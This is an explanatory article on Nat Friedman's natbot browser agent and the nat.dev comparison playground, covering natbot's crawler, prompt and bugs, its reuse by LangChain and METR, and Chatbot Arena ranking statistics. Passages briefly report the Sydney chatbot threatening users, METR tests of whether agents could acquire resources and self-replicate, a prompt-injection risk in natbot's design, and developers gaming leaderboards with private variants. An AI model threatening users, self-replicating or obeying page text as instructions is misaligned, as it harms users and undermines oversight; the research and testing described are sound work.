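# Nat Friedman's natbot and nat.dev: an early browser agent and a playground for comparing language models

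## Friedman and language models before natbot

natbot and nat.dev are two small pieces of software that Nat Friedman, an American technology executive and investor, released in 2022 and 2023. natbot connected GPT-3, a language model made by the company OpenAI, to a web browser and used the model's output to decide what to click or type next. Programs of that kind now go by the name of browser agents. nat.dev was a web page on which a visitor could send one question to several language models and read the answers together. Both were side projects, and Friedman came to them after two decades in open-source software and about two years of trying to turn GPT-3 into something people would use every day.

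### From open source to Meta

As a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1996, Friedman met the programmer Miguel de Icaza on a chat network that Friedman had set up for users of the Linux operating system. In 1999 the two founded Ximian, which wrote applications for GNOME, a free desktop for Linux. Novell bought Ximian in 2003, and until January 2010 Friedman ran Novell's strategy for open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. In 2011 he and de Icaza started Xamarin, which sold tools for writing phone apps on Microsoft's .NET platform. Microsoft bought Xamarin in 2016.

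Friedman had been at Microsoft for less than two years when he sent its chief executive, Satya Nadella, a short memo proposing that the company buy GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code. Friedman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that Nadella answered within six or seven minutes. Microsoft announced the purchase in June 2018 for $7.5 billion, and Friedman became GitHub's chief executive that October. On his first morning he showed his managers a public list of users' complaints, sorted by votes, and asked them to fix one by the end of the day. He wanted another fix every day for the next hundred days. Some of what GitHub shipped this way was bad, he said, but he quickly learned which teams were good and which parts of the code had problems.

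In November 2021, he announced that he was leaving GitHub. Building anything with AI there had meant coordinating people at GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, and he wanted to work in small teams again. He turned to investing with Daniel Gross, who had founded an early search start-up and then worked on AI at Apple. In June 2025, Friedman joined Meta to help lead its new AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. He is now its head of product, according to *Мета визнає, що схожість Muse та OpenClaw не є випадковістю* (Сизов, 2026), a September report on Meta's AI assistant.

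### How developers used GPT-3 in 2022

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, works on tokens, pieces of text that average about four characters in English. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this to write a whole paragraph. Developers used GPT-3 through a paid interface over the internet. Their programs sent text and received the model's continuation, and OpenAI charged by the token.

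In 2022, most of the skill in using a language model lay in writing the prompt, the text given to the model. A prompt could hold an instruction, the material to work on, and a handful of worked cases known as few-shot examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI that introduced GPT-3, gives a simple example. The prompt starts with an instruction to translate English to French, lists a few pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and stops after the word "cheese". The likeliest continuation is the French for cheese. The examples make that kind of continuation much more probable without any retraining, and replacing them with examples of another task gets the model to do that task instead, more or less well. By 2022 OpenAI was also selling versions with extra training in following instructions, so a plain request often worked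 with no examples at all.

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. The original GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, and the best versions on sale in 2022 had roughly twice that, or about 3,000 English words. The instruction, the examples, the material and the answer all had to fit inside it. A short email fits easily, but the code behind a shopping site's front page can run to hundreds of thousands of characters, which is far too long. GPT-3 also kept nothing from one request to the next, so a developer who wanted its tenth answer to take account of the first nine had to paste them, or a summary of them, back into the prompt.

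GPT-3 could only produce text. It could write "click the button marked Add to cart", but it couldn't click the button. For that, a developer had to write a second program around the model. This program read the page, reduced it to text that fit the model's context window, added the user's goal and a list of permitted commands, and sent everything to the model. It then checked whether the reply matched one of the commands, carried it out in the browser, read the changed page and started again. The model supplied only one step of this cycle, so the information it received and the actions it could take depended on the code for the other steps.

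Friedman made a related point to Patel about Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft had released a few weeks earlier and that had threatened some of its users. He thought it wasn't scary only because nobody had connected it to anything. He thought it would be less funny if it had access to a company's personnel systems or could post jobs on a site for gig workers.

### Copilot and the trouble with demonstrations

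GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, while Friedman was running GitHub. He was immediately sure that GitHub should build something with it, but he didn't know what. He wrote to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman at OpenAI, who were already trying the model on code, and assigned a couple of engineers to the problem. This eventually led to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. By 2023 automatic completion seemed a "trivially obvious" choice to him, since these models work by continuing text, but his team didn't start with that idea.

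The team's first prototype was a chatbot that answered programming questions, like an automated Stack Overflow. It was impressive in demonstrations, but Friedman told Patel that in use, about 25 percent of its answers were incredible and the other 75 percent were wrong and useless. These figures are rough, since he was speaking from memory almost three years later and didn't describe a set of test questions. Even a rough ratio helps explain why the chatbot did better in demonstrations than in use. A presenter can pick a question it answers well, but a programmer with a real problem has to work out whether each answer is right.

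Next the engineers tried generating whole functions on request, with several versions for the programmer to choose from, but this was tiring to use. Short completions in a drop-down menu were better but still not right. A combination of fairly small decisions finally worked. Alex Graveley, one of the engineers, suggested using the cursor's position in the structure of the code, so that Copilot would propose an entire block if the cursor was at the start of one and finish the current line anywhere else. The proposal appeared in grey inside the editor, as Gmail already did with email, so the programmer never had to ask for it. The team also chose a model small enough to respond quickly but large enough to be accurate. All this took four or five months of tinkering, including the dead ends.

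Friedman knew Copilot was promising when he saw the retention figures. Several hundred GitHub engineers were trying it internally, and more than 60 percent of those who installed it were still using it 30 days later. He added that "40 something percent" had switched it off, which brings the total to more than 100 percent, so the figures are approximate. The early users worked for the company making the tool, and their chief executive was very keen on it, so their retention is weak evidence of how programmers elsewhere would have responded. It is still much better evidence than a demonstration, because Copilot showed people suggestions all day long and anyone who found them a nuisance had every reason to turn them off.

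"Every AI product has a fantastic demo," Friedman said of the episode, and he had learned that this was not enough to make the product good. The account also suggests, although he did not put it in these terms, that how reliable a model needs to be depends a good deal on the consequences of its errors and on who catches them. Copilot's model made plenty of mistakes as well, but a programmer could glance at a wrong suggestion, shown in grey, and dismiss it by continuing to type. With the chatbot, she had to read a wrong answer and try it before she found out that it was wrong.

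By that standard a browser agent is a harder product than either. Its mistakes accumulate, and they take effect before anyone has checked them unless a person approves each step. A model that gets each action right 90 percent of the time would look superb in a short video, but if an errand takes ten actions and the errors are independent, its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. In a real errand, the agent can sometimes go back and correct a wrong click, but some wrong clicks spend money.

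Friedman told Patel that the percentage of users' code written by Copilot rose from the low twenties when it shipped to more than 50 by March 2023, as the models and the prompting improved. The same design had become far more useful in under two years. This gave him a reason to build prototypes for tasks that GPT-3 could not yet do well, even if the prototypes were flaky.

### The 2022 call for AI products

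In the summer of 2022, Friedman and Gross published an appeal for people to start building products on the new models. The funding programme behind the appeal, AI Grant, offered start-ups money and credit for Microsoft's cloud computers. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, recalled the appeal when he introduced them on stage in spring 2026, in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*. He said they had noticed that AI research was producing incredible breakthroughs while nobody was really focused on products, and had said so a couple of months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

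Collison was being generous to his guest, and "nobody" is too strong, since Copilot was on sale by that summer. His dates are also a little loose. In the same introduction he placed Copilot's launch in 2020, a year before GitHub let outside programmers try it. But the sentiment he described matches what Friedman told Patel much closer to the time. Friedman thought new technology passes from hardware makers to researchers, then to tinkerers, and then into products. In AI the tinkerers had barely begun. Most of the models' abilities had not left the laboratories that trained them, and the laboratories did not know what the models could do either. "Until you get your hands on it, you don't really know," Friedman said, and he thought ChatGPT's success had taken OpenAI by surprise.

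He seems to have counted himself among the tinkerers. When Patel asked him why he got so much done, he said it took little to make him try something. He jumped into projects on impulse, he said, and many of them did not work. natbot came weeks after the call for products.

### Earlier attempts to put a model in a browser

Others had used language models to browse the web before Friedman did. OpenAI published the most thorough of these earlier efforts in December 2021, when Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues described WebGPT, a system meant to have GPT-3 answer open-ended questions, of the sort people post on Reddit, by looking things up. They built a text-only browser. At each step the model received the question, a passage from the current page and a record of its recent actions, and replied with one command from a fixed list. It could run a search, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on the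 page, go back, or save a quotation to cite later. When it had enough material, it wrote an answer with references.

WebGPT needed more than a prompt. The researchers first had people answer questions in the same text browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then they collected people's judgements about which of two answers was better, trained a second model to predict those judgements, and used it to choose the best of many attempts. Human judges preferred the best system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 percent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69 percent of the time. These results were good evidence that a language model could usefully navigate and read the web, but none of WebGPT's commands filled in a form or bought anything.

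Sharif Shameem, a developer known for his early GPT-3 experiments, gave GPT-3 access to the Chrome browser with the objective "please buy me Airpods", and wrote on Twitter that the result was "pretty interesting". He didn't say in his two-sentence post how many attempts he made or whether any AirPods arrived, so this is weaker evidence than WebGPT. His experiment closely resembled natbot, in that he gave a general-purpose model an ordinary browser and an errand stated in everyday words.

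The third effort came from Adept, a start-up whose founders included former Google researchers. In September 2022 Adept showed ACT-1, a model it had trained to operate software. ACT-1 worked through a Chrome extension, receiving a representation of the page and responding with clicks, typing and scrolling. In the company's videos a user typed a request in plain English, such as one for a family house in Houston within a certain budget, and the model used the property site's search filters. The videos showed longer and more practical tasks than any Shameem had described, but Adept had chosen what to show, and Friedman had learned from his experience with his own chatbot to discount that kind of evidence.

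Friedman posted his own demonstration about two weeks later, on 29 September. In the thread, natfriedman (2022) wrote that Shameem's "hack from a while back" had inspired him, along with Adept's "impressive work". He did not mention WebGPT. Two people who replied had been trying much the same thing independently, one of them using screenshots of the page instead of its code. natbot was early but not first, and Friedman never claimed it was. He promised to publish the source code shortly so that others could try it and improve it.

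## natbot: what its code and demonstration show

Friedman announced natbot at 23:38 UTC on 29 September 2022 and created its GitHub page four minutes later, according to timestamps in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. He had worked on it for a couple of days. On Twitter, he called it "pretty neat" but "quite flakey", and in the next post "just a toy". The hardest part had been getting a page's contents out of Chrome and into a form that GPT-3 could process in a single prompt. Alex, a freelancer he found on the hiring site Upwork, helped him "a ton" with this. Friedman had hardly worked on the prompt yet and thought it could be improved a lot.

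### One cycle, from page to click

The most complete surviving record of how natbot worked is a modified copy in LangChain, an open-source library for building programs on language models. The description below is of LangChain's version, which may differ in places from Friedman's. His posts confirm the basic method, which was to extract the page with Playwright and give GPT-3 the whole thing in one prompt.

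natbot uses Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a browser, to open a visible window of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on. The crawler, the part of natbot that reads pages, then takes a snapshot of the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page, with the position and size of each item.

Most of that tree is useless to a language model. The crawler skips twelve kinds of element, including scripts, style rules, vector drawings and embedded frames, and drops anything entirely outside the visible area. It then puts the words inside a link or button on the same line as that link or button, because web pages often nest a short label inside several layers of formatting. It gives each remaining item a type and a number, so Google's search box becomes `<input id=8 alt="Search"></input>`. The crawler also stores the coordinates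 of each item's centre but doesn't send them to the model.

The prompt starts with instructions and three worked examples, and ends with the current page text, the objective, the page's address and the previous command. GPT-3 has to answer with SCROLL UP, SCROLL DOWN, CLICK with a number, TYPE with a number and some text, or TYPESUBMIT, which works like TYPE but then presses Enter. Ordinary code looks up the number and clicks at the stored coordinates, so GPT-3 only has to pick a line from a numbered list. The crawler then takes a new snapshot of the page and renumbers the elements.

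The experiment that inspired Friedman (Shameem, 2021) handled oversized pages differently. It split each page among several prompts, each producing one proposed action, and used another prompt to choose between the proposals. natbot needed only one request per step, but it left out whatever didn't fit in the prompt.

In his posts and GitHub notes, Friedman identifies the model only as GPT-3, without giving a version. The prompt's length narrows down the version a little. In LangChain's copy, the page text can run to 4,500 characters, and the fixed instructions and examples are about as long. Together they come to more than 2,200 tokens, too many for the original GPT-3. If natbot had the same limit on page text, a full page would have needed a later version.

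It is also unconfirmed whether a person approved each command before it ran. In *nat/natbot*, a note on his programming blog the next day, Simon Willison (2022) called the project an "extremely devious hack" with "a chat-style interface for driving the browser". This description suggests that someone stayed at the keyboard, but it doesn't establish whether the program waited for approval at every step. LangChain's version leaves this choice to the developer, since the part that calls the model returns a line of text without acting on it.

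### The Anchorage example

The first worked example in the prompt starts on Google's front page. The crawler has reduced the page to 18 lines, which cover links such as About and Gmail, the logo, the search box, three buttons and the footer. The objective is to find a two-bedroom house for sale in Anchorage, Alaska, for under $750,000. The sample answer is TYPESUBMIT 8 "anchorage redfin". Redfin is a property listing site.

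To carry this out, the program splits the answer into a command, a number and a piece of text. It looks up item 8, the search box, and clicks its centre to place the cursor there. It then types "anchorage redfin" and presses Enter. After Google's results load, the crawler takes its next snapshot, and the program sends the prompt again with the TYPESUBMIT line as the previous command. According to the instructions, the next command should probably be a CLICK on one of the results.

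The search command is part of the prompt, where it shows GPT-3 what a good answer looks like. GPT-3 didn't write it, so it doesn't show how often the model produced something as good by itself. The search sensibly leaves out the price and the number of bedrooms, since Redfin has filters for both. Google's front page doesn't mention Redfin, so a model that answered this way would be drawing on its training.

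It also stops before the errand gets difficult. The third example goes a little further, in which the user requests a table for four at 8 pm at Dorsia, the restaurant that the narrator of *American Psycho* can't get into. The page comes from the booking site OpenTable and is dated 28 September 2022, the day before the release, so it is probably a copy of the live site. It is set to two people at 7 pm. Both settings appear as plain text, and the instructions allow clicks only on links, buttons and inputs, so a model that followed them couldn't directly change the party size on that page. The sample answer avoids the problem by typing the restaurant's name into the search box.

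LangChain's crawler shows how this can happen. It labels an item as text unless it is a link, an input, an image or a button, or has code attached that responds to clicks. It can therefore label drop-down menus as text, and these are common on shopping and booking sites.

A smaller error is that the examples number items from one, while LangChain's code numbers them from zero. On the same Google page, the search box would therefore be number 7 and the voice search button number 8. A model that copied the 8 from the example instead of reading the page would click the voice search button.

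### How the limits affect an errand

LangChain's copy passes the model only the first 4,500 characters of the page text. A line such as `<link id=12>Advertising</link>` uses 30 characters, mostly for markup, so the limit allows about 150 short links. On a big shopping site, the menus at the top could take up much of this space, leaving the model little to choose from except menu items. Scrolling only partly helps, because each scroll moves the page by exactly one window height. If the limit cuts off items at the bottom of one view, the next view starts below them and the model never receives them.

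The code also truncates the page's URL to 100 characters. Sites often put search filters at the end of a long URL, so truncation can remove evidence that the price limit the model just set is in effect.

Another problem with scrolling is that the model doesn't receive its position on the page. The crawler contains a line for reporting this, but the calculation is disabled, and the placeholder left in its place always gives 1 to 2 percent. Even that figure never reaches the model. At the bottom of a page, the model can therefore keep issuing SCROLL DOWN with no direct sign that the page has stopped moving. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a browsing tool built on natbot for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. To deal with this problem, one of the agents received the text of earlier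 pages along with its past commands, so it could detect that a scroll had changed nothing.

Clicking after a scroll looks broken in LangChain's copy too. The code treats an item's position as its distance from the top of the page, both when testing whether the item is visible and when clicking on it, but Playwright counts from the top of the window. After one scroll of 1,080 pixels, the window height LangChain sets, every click would land below the bottom edge of the window. This is inferred from the code, not from a recorded failure, but Kinniment and colleagues ran into something similar. Their tool listed items outside the active window, and a person had to scroll the page before a typing command would work. They had changed the crawler a lot by then, so their bug may have had another cause.

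natbot's memory consists of one previous command. The model doesn't get the page on which it issued that command, or anything from before it. If it opens a product, finds it sold out and returns to the results, it may well open the same product again two steps later. It can't compare the prices of two flights on different pages, because the first price is gone by the time the second appears. And although the live prompt has a line for the previous command, none of the three examples does, so they don't show the model how to use it.

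The instructions also state that the model always starts on Google. It has no command for entering an address, so it has to reach every site through search results, even when the user has named the site. LangChain's code opens a fresh browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. A task such as reordering last month's groceries would therefore require logging in, and the model has no password unless the user puts one in the objective.

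The missing commands are perhaps the most serious limit. The model can't signal that it has finished, so the program will keep requesting commands after the hat is in the basket unless a person or some other code stops the loop. There is no command for going back, so after a wrong click the model has to find a link that leads out. It also can't ask the user questions. Someone who wants a new hat probably has preferences about size and price, and the model has to guess them.

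natbot's typing function clicks on a box and types without clearing it, so the text of a second search attempt can get mixed in with the first. The crawler ignores embedded frames, which many shops use for card details. It handles a single tab, and before each click it removes any link setting that would open a new one.

Friedman knew about several of these weaknesses. In *natbot*, posted on GitHub under the name nat, he listed five ideas for improvement: a better prompt, chains of prompts, a recorder for human feedback that could supply better few-shot examples, a better conversion of the DOM, and the use of several tabs. The first four concern what the model receives and how the program queries it, and only the last would add a new ability. The list doesn't include a way to stop or to check with the user before paying, which is understandable for a toy that was a few days old.

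### The demonstration as evidence

Friedman's video is good evidence that a general-purpose model with no special training in browsing could run the loop, receiving a description of a page and returning commands that controlled a real browser. It is very weak evidence of how often this worked, because he didn't publish a set of tasks chosen in advance, how he defined success, or the number of attempts he made.

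The number of attempts matters because even an unreliable agent is likely to succeed once if it is run enough times. If an agent completes an errand with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time therefore has about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one clean recording in ten attempts. There is no sign that Friedman picked his recording this way, and he told everyone that natbot was flaky, but the video alone is not enough to rule it out.

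Repeated runs are also necessary because the model settings that LangChain suggests include some randomness, so the same errand on the same page can produce different commands. A fair test would run each errand several times, count the successes, and record how often a person stepped in. Later researchers measured other agents' success rates on fixed tasks.

The few failures that people reported are more informative. Shameem added to his announcement that his agent reached the product page for the AirPods and then "got sidetracked with Walmart's privacy policy". One of the first people to try natbot told natfriedman in a reply that it was "super cool to play around with", but that Walmart's site had blocked it as a bot after about five seconds. A better model wouldn't necessarily have fixed that. In another reply, someone suggested imitating the jagged way people move a mouse. That might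 work for a while, but a shop that doesn't want automated visitors can change its checks too.

### Who reused natbot, and what they changed

By July 2024, 1,881 people had starred natbot on GitHub (roughly, bookmarked it publicly) and users had made 281 copies to modify, according to Ecosyste.ms. These are large numbers for a program that Friedman presented as a toy, but they measure interest rather than use, since a person can star a project without running it.

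Kinniment and colleagues at METR adapted natbot for tests of whether agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could acquire resources and copy themselves, because some of the tasks required the web. They kept its division into a crawler, a set of near-English commands and a loop that wraps each page in a prompt. Although the models were much stronger, the commands and the loop changed very little, apart from bug fixes and work to make runs repeatable. The crawler "evolved significantly" as they improved it on four jobs: finding the BBC's ten most-read articles, buying a web domain, buying something from Amazon and logging in to Gmail. This fits Friedman's remark that reading the page had been the hardest part.

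Even then, the results were mixed. In one run, an agent tried to sign up with two web-hosting companies. A security check deterred it from signing up with the first, and it got stuck clicking the wrong element on the second company's site. The researchers thought their browsing tool could be much better, and warned against treating their results as the most such agents could do.

Other developers thought the model should write code instead of choosing what to click. Yihui He built ActGPT with a partner at a Scale AI hackathon, and pointed readers to natbot as a different approach. He argued that GPT-3 had never been trained to navigate a browser but had been trained on a lot of code. So ActGPT's user wrote out the steps in English, and the model turned them into a script for Selenium, an older tool for controlling browsers. In the demonstration, the script looked up ChatGPT on Wikipedia,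 had the model write a tweet about it and posted the tweet.

A script of this kind can wait three seconds, collect text from one page and use it on another, none of which natbot's commands can do. A person can also read the script before it runs. But the user has to do the planning, and writing an instruction like "find a textbox near the element" requires knowing quite a lot about how web pages work. The model also writes its code without having seen the page, so an unexpected pop-up can make the whole script fail. With natbot, the user only had to state a goal, and the model received an updated view of the page before every step.

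BrowserPilot, a later package, took its basic structure and prompts from ActGPT. Its developer credited Friedman with the idea of simplifying a page's code and having GPT-3 pick out elements from it. BrowserPilot ran the model's Python code directly on the user's computer, which its developer warned was not considered safe. He also found it concerning that a newer OpenAI model kept trying to load extra software modules, and he removed those lines by hand. natbot's short list of commands looks safer by comparison. natbot could still buy the wrong thing if the model gave a bad answer, but it couldn't delete the user's files except through a web page that allowed it.

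LangChain included natbot as a component called NatBotChain, with a security warning. The browser can open any address, including pages on a company's internal network and files on the computer where it runs. If a company offered NatBotChain to the public, strangers could therefore read pages and files that only the company's server can reach. LangChain advised developers to control who could use NatBotChain and to isolate the server. The warning doesn't cover prompt injection, in which a model mistakes text on a page for instructions from its user, although natbot put page text and instructions into the same prompt.

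The adaptation also seems to have introduced a serious bug. LangChain's crawler adds words to a link only if the link's list of words already contains something. The list always starts empty, so the words are never added. As written, the code would give the model a list of numbered links, many of them without text, and would leave out plain buttons. The page descriptions in natbot's prompt include link text, so Friedman's version presumably worked. Running LangChain's copy is therefore a poor way to judge natbot's performance.

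LangChain deprecated NatBotChain (advised developers to stop using it) in version 0.2.13 and planned to remove it from the main library in version 1.0. It remains available in a separate package, langchain-classic. Its reference page still includes the security warning and a sample line of code that asks natbot to "Buy me a new hat." That line calls a method that LangChain had earlier replaced with an error message.

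## nat.dev: how it was built and what side-by-side comparison shows

natbot used one model from one company. By early 2023 several companies were selling language models and others were giving theirs away, so anyone building on them had to choose, and trying each one meant opening another account or installing the model by hand. Friedman wanted one playground (a web page for trying prompts and settings without writing a program) that covered all of them.

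### A bounty on Replit

As with natbot, Friedman looked for a freelancer, this time by posting the job on Replit Bounties, a marketplace run by Replit, which makes an online tool for writing software. Replit (2023) described the hiring in a Twitter thread that April. Applications began arriving within days, and the job went to Zain Huda, an applicant who had already posted a working prototype on Twitter. His first version had text streaming, highlighting and a temperature control, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs. A second developer, Alex Lourenco, then added the model comparison that made the site known, set up the hosting and did the final polishing.

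Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Matt Huang of the investment firm Paradigm helped pay for the work, according to PulseAugur's *Nat Friedman launches popular LLM comparison tool via Replit Bounties*. Plushcap describes them as "co-founders", probably a slip for "co-funders".

Replit said nat.dev had "tens of thousands" of users by April 2023, and called it the "#1 LLM Comparison Tool" in the title of a blog post dated 10 April. Replit was advertising its marketplace and gave no figures for any rival in the thread, so the ranking means little. The number of users is more believable, but many of them may not have come to compare models. Replit wrote that demand for "free GPT" was so strong that the developers quickly had to limit each visitor's usage.

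The site was running by February 2023, when it was already the most popular tool of its kind, according to Plushcap's summary. Product Hunt's *nat.dev* (2023) gives a launch date of 15 March, but this is probably when someone listed it there.

At first, nat.dev was free to use, although the companies behind the models charged for every token. One developer worked out how to call the site from other programs and published the code. Ecosyste.ms' *Python OpenPlayground API* describes the code as a way to reach ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude for free, and also warns that nat.dev was going to start deleting accounts that used it this way. A paid version evidently followed, since one of the questions that Ecosyste.ms lists from the project's GitHub page is whether "paid nat.dev" included a GPT-4 model with a longer context window. It is unclear what the paid version cost or whether the site still runs.

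### From one prompt to several answers

A visitor chose models and typed a prompt. The site's server sent the prompt to each provider in that provider's format and passed the answers back to the browser token by token, so several answers appeared on the page at the same time. Replit described this as racing the models against each other.

The most important setting was temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. A model gives every possible next token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ. The software divides the scores by the temperature *T* and converts them into probabilities:

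*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes them to about 94 and 6 percent, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 67 and 33 percent. Raising the temperature therefore makes answers less repeatable and odd choices more common.

The same temperature affects models differently, because some start with more lopsided probabilities than others. In The Decoder's *Playground lets you easily compare large language model performance*, the reviewer complained that nat.dev's controls applied to all models at once, which could make a comparison unfair. A visitor could get around this by running one model several times in parallel with different settings. The developers seem to have fixed the problem later, since *openplayground* (Friedman, Huda and Lourenco, 2023),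 the notes published with the site's code, lists separate settings for each model as a feature.

The playground could also show token probabilities, which help a reader see whether an answer was much more likely than the alternatives or only slightly. Suppose a model gives 1912 as the date of an event with a probability of 51 percent, and 1913 has 46 percent. Another run could easily produce 1913, but a reader couldn't tell that from the text alone. A high probability doesn't make the answer true, since a model can also assign a very high probability to the next word in a common mistake. Some providers didn't supply these probabilities, so the display worked only for some models.

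### The version for a laptop

Friedman released the code as openplayground in spring 2023. nat.dev was a website that Friedman's group ran and paid for, while openplayground is a program that anyone can install, though people often use the two names interchangeably. Two typed commands install the program and start a small web server, and the playground opens in the user's browser. The user supplies an API key for each commercial service, which is a password the provider uses to identify whom to charge.

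KDnuggets' *Explore LLMs Easily on Your Laptop with openplayground* (2023) recommended the program to beginners who found most models hard to set up. The title could mislead them slightly, because with a commercial model only the playground runs on the laptop, and the prompt still goes to OpenAI or Anthropic. But openplayground can also use models stored on the laptop, so the prompt never has to leave it. The program detects any models the user has already downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and it works with llama.cpp, which runs language models on ordinary computers.

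To add a model, a developer writes an entry in a settings file, with a default and a permitted range for each control, and then a function that sends the prompt and collects the reply. The design is simple enough that outsiders could keep the list of models current, which Replit presented as the point of opening the code. But someone still had to maintain the list, and every change in a provider's interface made more work. Other planned work included a cost counter and a measurement of the time before the first token appears. Both matter a lot when choosing a model for a product, and a reader can't work out either from the answers alone.

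The list of features ends with "Probably won't kill everyone."

### Friedman's case for access

Friedman gave Patel a more serious answer in March 2023, when Patel asked whether he was happy with how open source had turned out in AI. Friedman said his opinion had been changing, and he was increasingly worried about misuse and about something like an industrial accident. He wasn't particularly concerned in the short term, but he thought bad outcomes were possible in the long term and didn't know what to do about them. Still, he believed it was probably better on the whole for more people to tinker with the models, "at least in their current state."

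His example was Georgi Gerganov, the developer of llama.cpp, who a few days earlier had got Meta's LLaMA model running on an Apple laptop by storing each of the model's internal numbers in four bits instead of the usual sixteen. This shrinks a model with seven billion of these numbers from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5. Friedman had LLaMA running on his own machine and thought it was almost as good as GPT-3. He said that he had grown up among tinkerers and that people can try more things when they have more access.

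This is a good argument for finding out what models can do, and he had a fresh example from GPT-4. He had early access to it, but someone had told him only the night before that it was much better than GPT-3 at Korean and Japanese, a difference that a few testers could easily miss.

The argument is weaker as an answer to his own worries, since wide access also helps people discover harmful uses. He limited the argument to the models of the day, but didn't give a test for when a model would be too dangerous to share. The kind of access also matters, because the operators of nat.dev could slow down visitors or delete their accounts, but nobody can recall a model that people have already copied to their laptops. openplayground supported both kinds of access.

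Friedman also told Patel that he was puzzled by the lack of an open-source community working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers in the field were reluctant to publish their tools, so he expected that, at least for a while, there would be plenty of open work on making models more capable and none on making them safer.

### How much a few prompts prove

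A screenshot in The Decoder's review of nat.dev shows a row of models answering whether they are a banana. The reviewer concluded that OpenAI's GPT models were clearly ahead. Friedman agreed, calling their lead "depressing" and joking that OpenAI should be paying for the whole site because it was such good advertising. He added that some of the other models might only need more fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and more training on people's judgements of their answers.

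The review came out before Friedman released the code, so it describes the models of early 2023. The lead may well have been real, since a large gap in quality is obvious after a few prompts, but the reviewer gave no scores or test questions. The verdict was also soon out of date. In 2024, Willison reported that Anthropic's Claude 3 had overtaken GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes.

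Small gaps are much harder to detect. Take an invented case in which a user would prefer model A's answer on 60 percent of all the prompts she might ever write, and model B's on the other 40 percent. She tries *n* prompts, where *n* is odd, and picks the model that wins more of them. If the prompts are independent, the probability that she picks the wrong model is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) × 0.6^*k* × 0.4^(*n*−*k*), summed from *k* = 0 to (*n*−1)/2

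where *k* is the number of prompts that A wins and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. After one prompt she picks the wrong model 40 percent of the time. Five prompts only bring this down to 32 percent, although five feels like a fair trial to most people. With 101 prompts it is about 2 percent. If A is better on only 52 percent of prompts, she needs about 2,600 of them to be equally safe.

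Running one prompt a hundred times averages out the random choice of tokens, so it gives a good estimate of which model is better at that prompt. But the user wants to know which model will be better at prompts she hasn't written yet, and for that she needs to try different kinds of prompts. Five variations on the same question have much the same problem.

Testing more prompts also doesn't remove bias. Users picked the models on nat.dev by name, so they knew which company had produced each answer when they judged it. Someone who expects GPT-4 to win may read its vague answer as careful and a rival's as evasive. Speed could also influence users, because answers appeared as the models produced them and users could read the fastest one first.

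Comparing answers side by side also takes more reading. GitHub had this problem with the abandoned Copilot design that offered several versions of a function. The programmer pressed a key, waited, and then had to read three blocks of code. Friedman told Patel that most often none of them was good or the programmer couldn't tell which to pick. He thought GitHub had shown several versions to collect people's choices and use them to improve the model, so the programmers were doing extra work that mainly benefited GitHub. Reading three answers is a nuisance for someone who just wants a function, though it is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use for the next six months.

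### Blind voting on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena got very large numbers of people to do this reading. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators launched it in May 2023. *Chatbot Cage Match*, an early notice from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a visitor types a prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, or for a tie, and only then learns which models wrote them. In return for free use of good models, visitors give the researchers votes that the models' names can't have influenced.

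No visitor compares every pair of models, so the operators need a way to combine the votes. They use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single rating *R*. On the scale that the Arena borrowed from chess, the probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A computer then finds the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. Equal ratings give each model a 50 percent chance, and the 60 percent preference in the invented case corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. The formula can also compare two models that nobody has ever seen together. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, the odds for each are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying them gives A odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69 percent chance, of beating C.

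This only works if one number can describe a model's strength. If A is better at code and C is better at poetry, which one ranks higher depends on who votes, and the overall rating reflects a mix of prompts that may not match any one person's use.

Votes also record which answer people liked, which may not be the correct one. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues compared a sample of votes with the judgements of experts who could check facts. The experts agreed with the voters 72 to 83 percent of the time, and with each other about 79 to 90 percent. This is fairly reassuring for ordinary questions. But voters tend to favour long, neatly formatted answers, so in 2024 the operators added a statistical correction for style.

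A more damaging criticism came from Shivalika Singh and colleagues, who reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on the Arena and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If 27 equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the top rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

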